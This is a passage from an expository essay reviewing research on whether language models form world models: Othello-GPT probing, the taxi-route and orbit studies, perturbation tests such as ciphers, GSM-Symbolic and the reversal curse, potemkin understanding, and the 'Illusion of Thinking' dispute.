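The zombie argument depends on the strong sense, in which a coherent representation produces the model's answers. A railway timetable contains information about trains without understanding them, so a critic can accept that probes succeed and still deny that the model understands anything. A coherent representation that produces the answers is harder to dismiss, because we credit people with representations on the same grounds. The strong sense also matters for brittleness, since an incoherent picture would explain why a model does well on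 familiar tasks and fails on slight variations.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

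Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as A4 or E3, and the network learned only to predict the next one. Nobody told it the rules, that there was a board, or that C4 is next to B4. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

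Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. A probe that was itself a small neural network was wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so the low error was not due to the probe alone.

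To find out whether the network used this information, they edited it:

1. They gave Othello-GPT part of a game and recorded which moves it predicted.
2. They chose one square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe read black there instead of white. They repeated this in the later layers, which would otherwise partly restore the original board.
3. They let the network finish its computation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

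Judged against the edited board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. An error was either a legal move that the network missed or an illegal one that it included. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the network could not have memorised the right response.

The linear probes failed because of how the researchers had described the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network codes squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, which makes sense because both players follow the same rules. A black disc is "mine" before black's moves and "yours" before white's, so no fixed pattern in the activations stands for black. Linear probes for colour classified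 at most 75% of squares correctly, while those for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6%. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers were looking for the wrong description.

The result holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves and concluded that all had learned the board's layout.

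Othello-GPT seems to use shortcuts as well as its internal board to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network uses shortcuts because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game. Editing the internal board still changed the network's late-game predictions, so it seems to use the board then too.

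### Places and dates

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark looked for similar representations of the world in Llama 2, an ordinary language model. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of a name or headline to predict a place's location or the date of a historical figure, work of entertainment or news headline. The probes predicted new examples well in most cases, which suggested that the model had learned about space and time from text.

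Some of this success may come from spelling. A town whose name ends in "-ville" is probably not in Japan, and a probe can use such hints even if the model has learned nothing about the town. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates how much of a probe's R², the share of the variation in location that it explains, could come from names alone. Spelling accounted for half to two-thirds of the probes' R², both for places worldwide and for places in the United States. But the probes also recovered 63–77% of the variation that spelling left unexplained.

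These two findings are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that spelling alone gives an R² of 0.50 and the probe reaches 0.85. Spelling accounts for 0.50/0.85, or 59%, of the probe's score. The probe also gains 0.35 over spelling, which is 70% of the 0.50 that spelling leaves unexplained.

The evidence is much weaker for places within New York City, where the R² for the smaller Llama 2 model was only about 0.22. The re-analysis concludes that such scores cannot be used to distinguish knowledge of the city's layout from clues in place names. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole boroughs out of a probe's training data, the probe located places in those boroughs only slightly better than chance.

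Even a perfect probe would not prove that the model has a map. It would show that the activations for "Paris" carry the coordinates of Paris, but a table of cities and coordinates contains them too. Someone with a map can also work out which of two cities is further north and give distances between three cities that are consistent with each other. The probe doesn't test whether the model can do either, or whether it ever uses the coordinates.

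### A street map learned from taxi routes

Producing legal moves is not strong evidence of a world model either. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

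Vafa and colleagues designed tests that check sequences of moves, not just the next one. They based the tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. It implies that if two situations really differ, some sequence of moves is possible in one but not in the other. That sequence may be long, so checking only the next move can miss the difference.

Their two tests are easiest to see on a small street grid with eight corners in two rows. A, B, C and D run along the north side, with E, F, G and H directly below them. Two-way streets connect neighbouring corners.

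- **Compression.** Starting from A, the routes "east, south" and "south, east" both end at F. Anything a driver can do after one route is also possible after the other, such as going east twice to reach H. A model that allows this after only one of the routes is treating a single corner as two places.
- **Distinction.** Starting from A, "east" ends at B and "east, east" ends at C. The next turn can't tell these corners apart, because both have streets to the west, east and south. But a driver can go east twice from B and only once from C. A model that allows both turns from C has confused the two corners.

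A model "allows" a turn if it gives that turn a probability above 1%. To test compression, the researchers generated 30 continuations after one route and failed the model if it did not allow all 30 after the other route. To test distinction, they calculated precision (the share of differences implied by the model that are real) and recall (the share of real differences that the model detects).

They applied the tests to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on routes through Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The researchers took starting points and destinations from records of taxi rides and computed the turns between them. One model learned from the shortest routes, and another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from random wandering.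 Each training example consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Corner read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

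By the usual standards, all three models had learned the map. They produced valid routes for 96–99% of new pairs of places, and the model trained on shortest routes found the actual shortest route 97% of the time. But that model usually failed the compression test, which checks whether a model recognises that two routes have ended at the same corner. Even the model trained on random routes failed this test half the time, although it always passed when the researchers compared only the next turn.

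The compression test is strict, since a model fails if even one continuation in 30 is bad. The effect of detours is harder to explain away. At each turn, the researchers had a fixed probability of replacing the model's choice with another legal turn that kept the destination within reach. With random replacements, the proportion of valid routes changed as follows.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
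|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes would contain at least one, which is close to the share that the first model got wrong. A single detour was therefore probably enough to ruin most routes that contained one, whereas a driver with a map would plan a new route from the next corner.

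Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a generated route required one. The map for the model trained on random routes, the best of the three, still contained streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would need flyovers. To check whether occasional slips could have caused these false streets, the researchers took routes from the true map and introduced errors at the same rate as the model. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

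These models show why the weak sense isn't enough. A probe could identify the current corner from their activations more than 90% of the time, but the models had no consistent map.

### Why random games teach more than expert ones

The results from Othello-GPT and the taxi models seem to support opposite conclusions about whether predicting sequences produces a world model, but both can be correct because the outcome depends heavily on the training data. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two versions of Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games.

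| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 98% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Championship | 0% | 65% | 27% | 5% |

The famous edits to Othello-GPT's board, including those by Nanda and colleagues, were made to the version trained on random games, which has a nearly perfect world model by these standards. The version trained on championship games has the same design but almost none of this coherence.

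A likely reason is that strong players avoid most legal moves. A network can predict their moves by learning only what tends to happen in the positions they reach. Random games contain many kinds of positions, reached in many orders, so working out the board may be the easiest way to predict which moves are legal. Shortest routes similarly never include a wrong turn, so the model sees no examples of recovering from one. A system that learns to drive only from an expert's recordings has a similar problem.

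The comparison is imperfect because the random games outnumbered the championship games by nearly 180 to 1. The taxi models suggest that the amount of data alone isn't decisive. The model trained on routes with traffic was about 17 times larger than the one trained on plain shortest routes and had about ten times as many examples, but it did no better at compression or with detours.

The tests are also slightly unfair to a model trained on expert games. Such a model should give a terrible but legal move a probability below 1%, since no champion would play it, and this lowers its distinction recall. But that doesn't explain why a model would treat the same board as two different boards, or make illegal moves after an unexpected move.

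Most writing is more like expert games than random ones, because people describe what happens or what they find interesting, not a random sample of everything that could happen. But text is far more varied than championship Othello, and it includes mistakes, fiction and explicit statements of rules, so it's hard to predict from these experiments how coherent a language model's picture of the world will be.

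### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A world model in the strong sense should also help with new tasks. The history of astronomy provides a good example. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to falling objects and tides. The gravitational force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

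F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of correct examples to output the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model already represented masses and distances, but its predictions for the remaining forces were poor.

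They also used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find what law the predicted forces followed. The search returned a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five groups when the forces came from a simple method with access to the true masses and positions. The strange formulas probably mean little in themselves, since the search returns something even when the predictions follow no law.

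The study found a milder version of this problem in Othello. Models trained to output the whole board often got parts of it wrong, but their boards still implied the right set of legal moves. The models seemed to have kept mainly the information they needed to predict the next move. Even so, what they had learned about the board helped with new tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an identical network without that training.

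*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the original study, suggests that the orbit model failed partly because of how it received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. They gave their own models plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

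They then varied how many past positions a model could use. Two are enough in principle. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration, or the force divided by the planet's mass. A model that has only two positions must therefore work out something equivalent to the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

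This is roughly what Liu and colleagues found. Linear probes recovered the force from the two-position model with an R² of about 0.999, and the shape of the ellipse from the 100-position model with an R² of about 0.998. Probing each model for the other's quantities gave an R² of only about 0.9. The 100-position model, which fits ellipses, also made more accurate long-range predictions because noise affected it less. Training rewards accurate predictions, so it did not push the model toward Newton's method.

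The ellipse-fitting model therefore does have a consistent picture of its world, which works well for planets but would not help with a falling apple. Liu and colleagues rely on linear probes, so they have shown that the two-position model represents the force, but not that it could apply the law to a new task.

### Bags of heuristics

One proposal is that a model without a coherent world model produces its correct answers using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules of thumb that each work in some cases. In their orbit study, Vafa and colleagues cite two earlier investigations that found computations of this kind, one in a network trained on Othello and the other in language models doing arithmetic.

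The arithmetic study, by Nikankin and colleagues in 2024, traced how language models answer short sums. It found individual neurons that respond to simple patterns in the numbers, such as one of them falling within a certain range, and that make matching answers more probable. In an invented example, 47 + 38, one rule favours answers between 80 and 90 because the numbers are near 50 and 40, and another favours answers ending in 5 because the numbers end in 7 and 8. Neither rule performs addition, but 85 is the only answer that satisfies both.

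Such a model, like the translator that files words by their pairs of letters, can be right about cases it has never seen, but it will fail where its rules conflict or don't cover the case. The addition children learn at school is also a set of small rules, but together they work for numbers of any length.

A network can contain both heuristics and a world model. Othello-GPT apparently has both an internal representation of the board that it uses and shortcuts for the end of the game. Finding heuristics in a network therefore doesn't rule out a world model, though a network that has one may not always use it.

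### From small models to large ones

Othello-GPT, the taxi models and the orbit models are small networks that learned from one kind of sequence. Researchers build them because they can check each model against the known state of its world. The models' failures show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent world model, but they can't show that a frontier model lacks one, since it has learned from maps, textbooks and computer code as well as examples.

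The taxi study by Vafa and colleagues also tested several large language models directly, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. The clues "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" describe the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so a model should give the same verdict on any further statement after either pair. But in tests of this kind, GPT-4 was consistent for only 21% of the full or partial arrangements tested, and it detected only 56% of the real differences between situations. The puzzles are so small that their difficulty is unlikely to explain these results.

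The orbit study included a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading reasoning models of 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and an "outcome" for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest without being told that the outcomes were gravitational forces. In the published example, the outcome at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun is 728.3, so the outcome times the squared distance is about 0.0212. Under Newton's law this product is constant, so the outcome at the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), is 0.0212/656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

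Most of the models' answers were poor. All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so they probably knew it but failed to recognise that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three.

A broader test of everyday knowledge, EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), produced similar results for somewhat older models. Ivanova and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with more than 4,000 items on subjects such as social relations, physical interactions and space. An item might describe a man who has a lamp in front of him and turns either left or right. The sentence "The lamp is on his right" should be more probable after the left turn. Because the sentence is the same in both cases, a model can't succeed just by knowing which sentences are common. All 20 openly available models in the original study did worse than people. They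 did best on social matters and worst on physical and spatial relations, which is consistent with the trouble image-trained models have with rotating shapes.

Reasoning models and agents can keep their picture of the world outside their activations. A model can write down the board position after each move, or write a program that looks up streets on a real map and finds a new route after a detour. The compression and distinction tests need only a system's outputs, so researchers could apply them to a model together with its notes and tools.

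## How performance changes when a familiar task is altered

A model with an incoherent picture of the world may do well on familiar tasks and fail when a detail changes, as the route-finding models did after one detour. Researchers look for such failures with perturbation tests. They take a task that a model does well, change something that shouldn't matter to anyone who understands the task, and measure how far the score falls.

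### What a drop can show

Suppose a model solves 95% of a set of arithmetic problems, but only 80% after researchers change the names and numbers. The extra 15 points on the original set probably came from something other than arithmetic, such as having seen those problems in training. The drop is good evidence that the first score was too high, but it does little to show that the model can't do arithmetic, since the model still solved 80% of the altered problems.

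A drop in performance can also have less interesting causes. The new numbers may be larger, which makes the sums harder. The new wording may be unclear, so the model answers a different question than the researchers intended. The correct answer may be longer than the model's output limit. People may also do worse on the altered version, in which case the drop doesn't distinguish models from people. If the altered problems have been online long enough to enter the training data, the lack of a drop is inconclusive too.

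Some researchers go further and replace a rule of the task, telling the model the new one. People also often find unfamiliar rules harder, so a human comparison is especially important for these "counterfactual" tasks.

### Ciphers and improbable answers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". Anyone who can undo a shift of 13 can undo a shift of 12 in the same way. But the shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text, partly because puzzle forums use it to hide hints. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode the same sentence in both ciphers. It correctly decoded the shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but its answer for the shift of 12 was "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

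The wrong answer is fluent and has the right number of words, which suggests that the model was partly guessing at a likely sentence. To test this, the researchers kept the shift at 13 and varied the hidden message. The 51% accuracy mentioned earlier was for ordinary sentences from a news site, and the 13% was for sentences with unlikely words in a shuffled order.

They explain the effect with Bayes' theorem:

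P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

Only one output is correct, so a perfect decoder could ignore P(output), the general probability of the sentence. An imperfect decoder assigns some probability to wrong outputs, so P(output) affects its result. Suppose that, based on the letters alone, the correct but odd sentence is 9 times as likely as a wrong but ordinary one, and that the ordinary sentence is 20 times as common. The correct sentence then gets a probability of only 9/(9 + 20) ≈ 0.31.

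The same pattern appeared in other tasks.

| Task given to GPT-4 | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (result is an ordinary sentence) | 53% (result is improbable) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (most common variety) | 23% (rare variety) |

Poor spelling probably doesn't explain these results, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly. McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and claimed only that improbable versions of a task are harder for models, not that models can't do them.

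Their follow-up supports this caution. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It was far better than earlier models at rare versions of simple tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, so its worst results were about as good as GPT-4's on ordinary sentences.

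Some of the apparent improvement came from easy tests. The model sorted words equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when the researchers used only words beginning with "i", it did clearly worse in reverse order. It also produced much longer hidden reasoning for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common ones, although its accuracy was nearly the same.

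### New rules for arithmetic and the alphabet

Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), tested models on 11 tasks with changed rules. One was addition in base 9, which follows the same procedure as in base 10, except that the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. To add 57 and 26 in base 10, we add 7 and 6 to get 13, write 3 and carry 1, which gives 83. In base 9, 7 + 6 is still thirteen, but thirteen is one nine and four ones, so we write 4 and carry 1, which gives 84.

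GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9. The researchers also checked whether it understood the new base by asking simple questions, such as which number follows another. Models tended to do better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11. Their accuracy on the altered tasks was usually well above chance, so they seemed to have a partly general method as well as habits tied to the usual rules.

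Most people would probably make more mistakes in base 9 too, at least when hurried. A study by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell is more informative because it tested people and models on the same altered problems. In one puzzle, described in Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, "abcd" changes to "abce", and the task is to change "ijkl" in the same way. People and models both answer "ijkm". Lewis and Mitchell then gave them a reordered alphabet, such as one where "b" and "u" have swapped places. The letter after "t" is now "b", so "qrst" should change to "qrsb". People remained accurate, while every GPT model in the study got worse.

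This is one of the clearest differences between people and models on a matched test, but its cause is disputed. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2024 that the altered puzzles require finding a letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models are bad at this kind of counting. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people. The models may therefore have understood the analogy but failed to find the next letter. Mitchell, however, regards reliably doing the right thing in a new situation as the core of understanding, so this explanation is a weaker defense of the models under her definition.

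### School mathematics with changed numbers

GSM8K is a set of over 8,000 grade-school math word problems, popular enough that some have probably entered models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. On the original questions, 21 of the models scored above their typical range for the new versions. The drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

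Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much scores varied between sets of 100 questions that differed only in names and numbers. The gap between best and worst was more than 12 percentage points for one model and about 15 for another. They write that one would not expect this from a pupil who understood the mathematics. But chance alone produces large gaps. If a pupil has an 80% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of a score on 100 problems is

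√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18.

A later re-analysis also weakens the main result. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found a significant drop in only 8. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that the range did not increase significantly. After they accounted for the larger numbers, the drop remained significant in only 4 models.

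The causes seemed to differ between models. Phi-2's performance no longer dropped significantly when it could write a short program to do the calculation, which suggests that weak arithmetic caused the drop. For two other models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. The remaining models may also have been affected, because a test with only 100 original questions can miss a small drop. The analysis covers only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

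### Irrelevant clauses

The best known part of *GSM-Symbolic* adds a harmless remark to each problem. In its most famous example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The total is

44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190.

The altered version also mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so the answer doesn't change. But Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, a reasoning model, both subtracted the five and answered

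44 + 58 + (88 − 5) = 185.

Every model did worse on problems of this sort, and one lost more than 65 points. Even o1-preview declined significantly. Eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the remark, did not help the stronger models in the comparison but helped some weaker ones a lot.

Długosz and colleagues did not examine these problems, so their criticisms don't apply directly. The extra length is probably not the cause either. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), harmless padding changed accuracy by less than half a point when models answered directly, and by 1.6 points when they wrote out their working. The study also pairs each misleading remark with a filler sentence that contains the same number but suggests no calculation, so if a model fails only on the misleading remark, the number itself can't be the cause.

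Another explanation is that models treat the remark as relevant because people rarely mention irrelevant facts, especially in school problems. Pupils do this too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary school children how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Of 97 children, 76 calculated an answer from the numbers. Unlike the kiwi problem, this one has no solution, so the comparison is inexact, but it shows that people sometimes calculate without considering what the numbers mean. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give their altered problems to people. The kiwi error is a real failure of comprehension, but people may make similar errors more often than they assume.

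They also made some problems harder by adding clauses that do affect the answer, such as a discount on a phone bill. Accuracy fell as they added more clauses, but this is weaker evidence of brittleness because the new problems require more work.

### Facts learned in one direction

The "reversal curse", which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023, is a model's failure to use a fact in the opposite direction from the one in which it learned it. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Cruise as her son.

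One explanation is that the internet mentions Cruise far more often than his mother. To rule this out, the researchers invented people and trained models on sentences such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When they then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the correct name than a random one. Models do answer correctly if the sentence is in the prompt, so they can make the inference, but training on a fact stated in one direction doesn't let them recall it in the other.

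People have a milder version of this problem. Most can recite the alphabet much more easily forwards than backwards, but someone who remembers that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* would usually recognise the title as his.

The reversal curse seems to come from the order of prediction in training. Training a model to predict "Abyssal Melodies" after "Hawthorne" does not train it to predict "Hawthorne" after "Abyssal Melodies". Golovneva and colleagues reported in 2024 that training models on text in both directions largely removed the problem. This training gave the models no new contact with composers or music, so a lack of grounding is an unlikely cause. A reasoning model can sometimes avoid the problem by listing candidates and checking each in the forward direction, but only if the list includes the right one.

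### Potemkin understanding

A few good questions are usually enough for a teacher to tell whether a student understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and argues that it may not work for models. Its example is the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

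They call any way of sorting examples into correct and incorrect an interpretation. Let f\* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F_h the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S for which

if f is in F_h and f agrees with f\* on S, then f = f\*.

Keystone questions are chosen so that no person who misunderstands a concept could answer them all correctly. But if language models can misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would, a model could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress a Russian empress.

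Their slogan is that a human exam is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands as people do. The formal argument supports only a weaker condition, that the exam's questions expose any misunderstandings the model has, including ones that people don't have.

The ABAB rhyme-scheme failure described earlier comes from this study. When asked about its faulty line, GPT-4o correctly identified it as not rhyming. This makes the failure more puzzling, because a model that can recognise the error must have some information about how the words sound.

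Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones.

| Task after a correct definition | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
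| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate looks worse than it is because the researchers doubled the error rate. Classification is a yes-or-no task, so guessing is wrong half the time, and doubling the error rate makes 1 equivalent to guessing. The models were right about 72% of the time, which is well above chance but poor for anyone who understands the concept.

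A second test measured whether a model's judgments were consistent with its own examples. The model generated an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example of that concept. On the same doubled scale, GPT-4o scored 0.64 for incoherence, which means its judgment contradicted what it had generated about 32% of the time. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 0.04 and 0.03.

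The most serious objection to these measures is that they lack a measured human comparison. The argument depends on whether people who can define a concept can also use it, and many students can recite a definition that they can't apply. The researchers judged this from examples of failures that they thought no knowledgeable person would make. Their judgement seems right for rhyme, but less clearly so for writing a Shakespearean sonnet in perfect metre, or for spotting a psychological bias in a Reddit post, where the correct answer was the opinion of expert annotators.

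Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this by adding classification questions to the keystone. Even models that passed several extra questions often failed later ones. But the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly. Someone who is right 90% of the time would pass this test only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Their third test is harder to interpret. After answering a multiple-choice question correctly, a model wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers. In one case, a Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then rejected the answer. The average score was 0.62, again on a scale where 1 means guessing, and the researchers call it a lower bound on the true rate. But one correct multiple-choice answer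 would not show that a person understood a concept, and the test also counts a slip in following a family tree as a conceptual failure. This test and the previous one don't seem to measure the same thing, since o3-mini, the most coherent model in the previous test, scored 0.66 here, worse than the incoherent GPT-4o's 0.46.

These objections don't overturn the central finding that, in the models of 2024 and early 2025, a correct definition of a concept was a poor guide to whether the model could use it. The models' answers were still far better than chance, so the study doesn't show that they understood nothing.

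### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty can be increased step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of people across a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

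Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both failed completely at high difficulty. Giving models the solution procedure did not help. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which reasoning models failed, the models began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for more. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, took the results to confirm his long-standing claim that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data. He reports that Claude solved the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi less than 80% of the time and almost never solved it with eight discs.

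Critics quickly objected that the test measured how long an answer a model would write out. A tower of n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table shows results for a hypothetical model that uses 10 tokens per move and gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
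| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0% |

The models had a limit of about 64,000 tokens, so on these assumptions they could not have written out the answer for 13 or more discs. Even a small, constant error rate per move would have made accuracy collapse before that. But neither the token limit nor a constant error rate explains Claude's failure at eight discs. If it solved seven discs 80% of the time and its error rate per move stayed the same, it should have solved eight discs about 0.8² = 64% of the time. The models may have cut long answers short. Critics pointed to outputs in which a model described the pattern and said it would not list every move.

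*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen that listed Claude Opus as a co-author, made the objection about output limits and the more damaging objection that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, so models scored zero on puzzles that nobody could solve. Lawsen also reported that models could solve the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi when allowed to answer with a short program. He later described the reply as a joke that contained errors, but the point about unsolvable puzzles is correct. The success with programs is weaker evidence, because many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi.

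Later tests supported parts of both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the tower a few moves at a time, so that output length was mostly no longer a constraint. The models still had trouble at around eight discs. But models solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had solutions. In another 2025 study, Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve a 20-disc tower, which takes over a million moves, without an error. They used a separate model call for each move, gave it the strategy and the current position, and used voting to catch mistakes. Language models can evidently follow the procedure one step at a time if a harness tracks the state.

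One of Apple's comparisons also holds up despite the objections. Claude could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but failed after about four in a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve, so length can't explain the difference. The Apple researchers suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare online, so models had seen few of them. This resembles the effect of rare ciphers.

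Marcus concedes that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, and calls this the weakness in Apple's argument. He replies that people fail because their memory is limited, which doesn't excuse a computer, and that AGI should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable demand to make of a useful machine, but it is a stricter standard than understanding, since a person can lose track after 150 moves and still understand the rules.

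### Which failures remain, and whether grounding explains them

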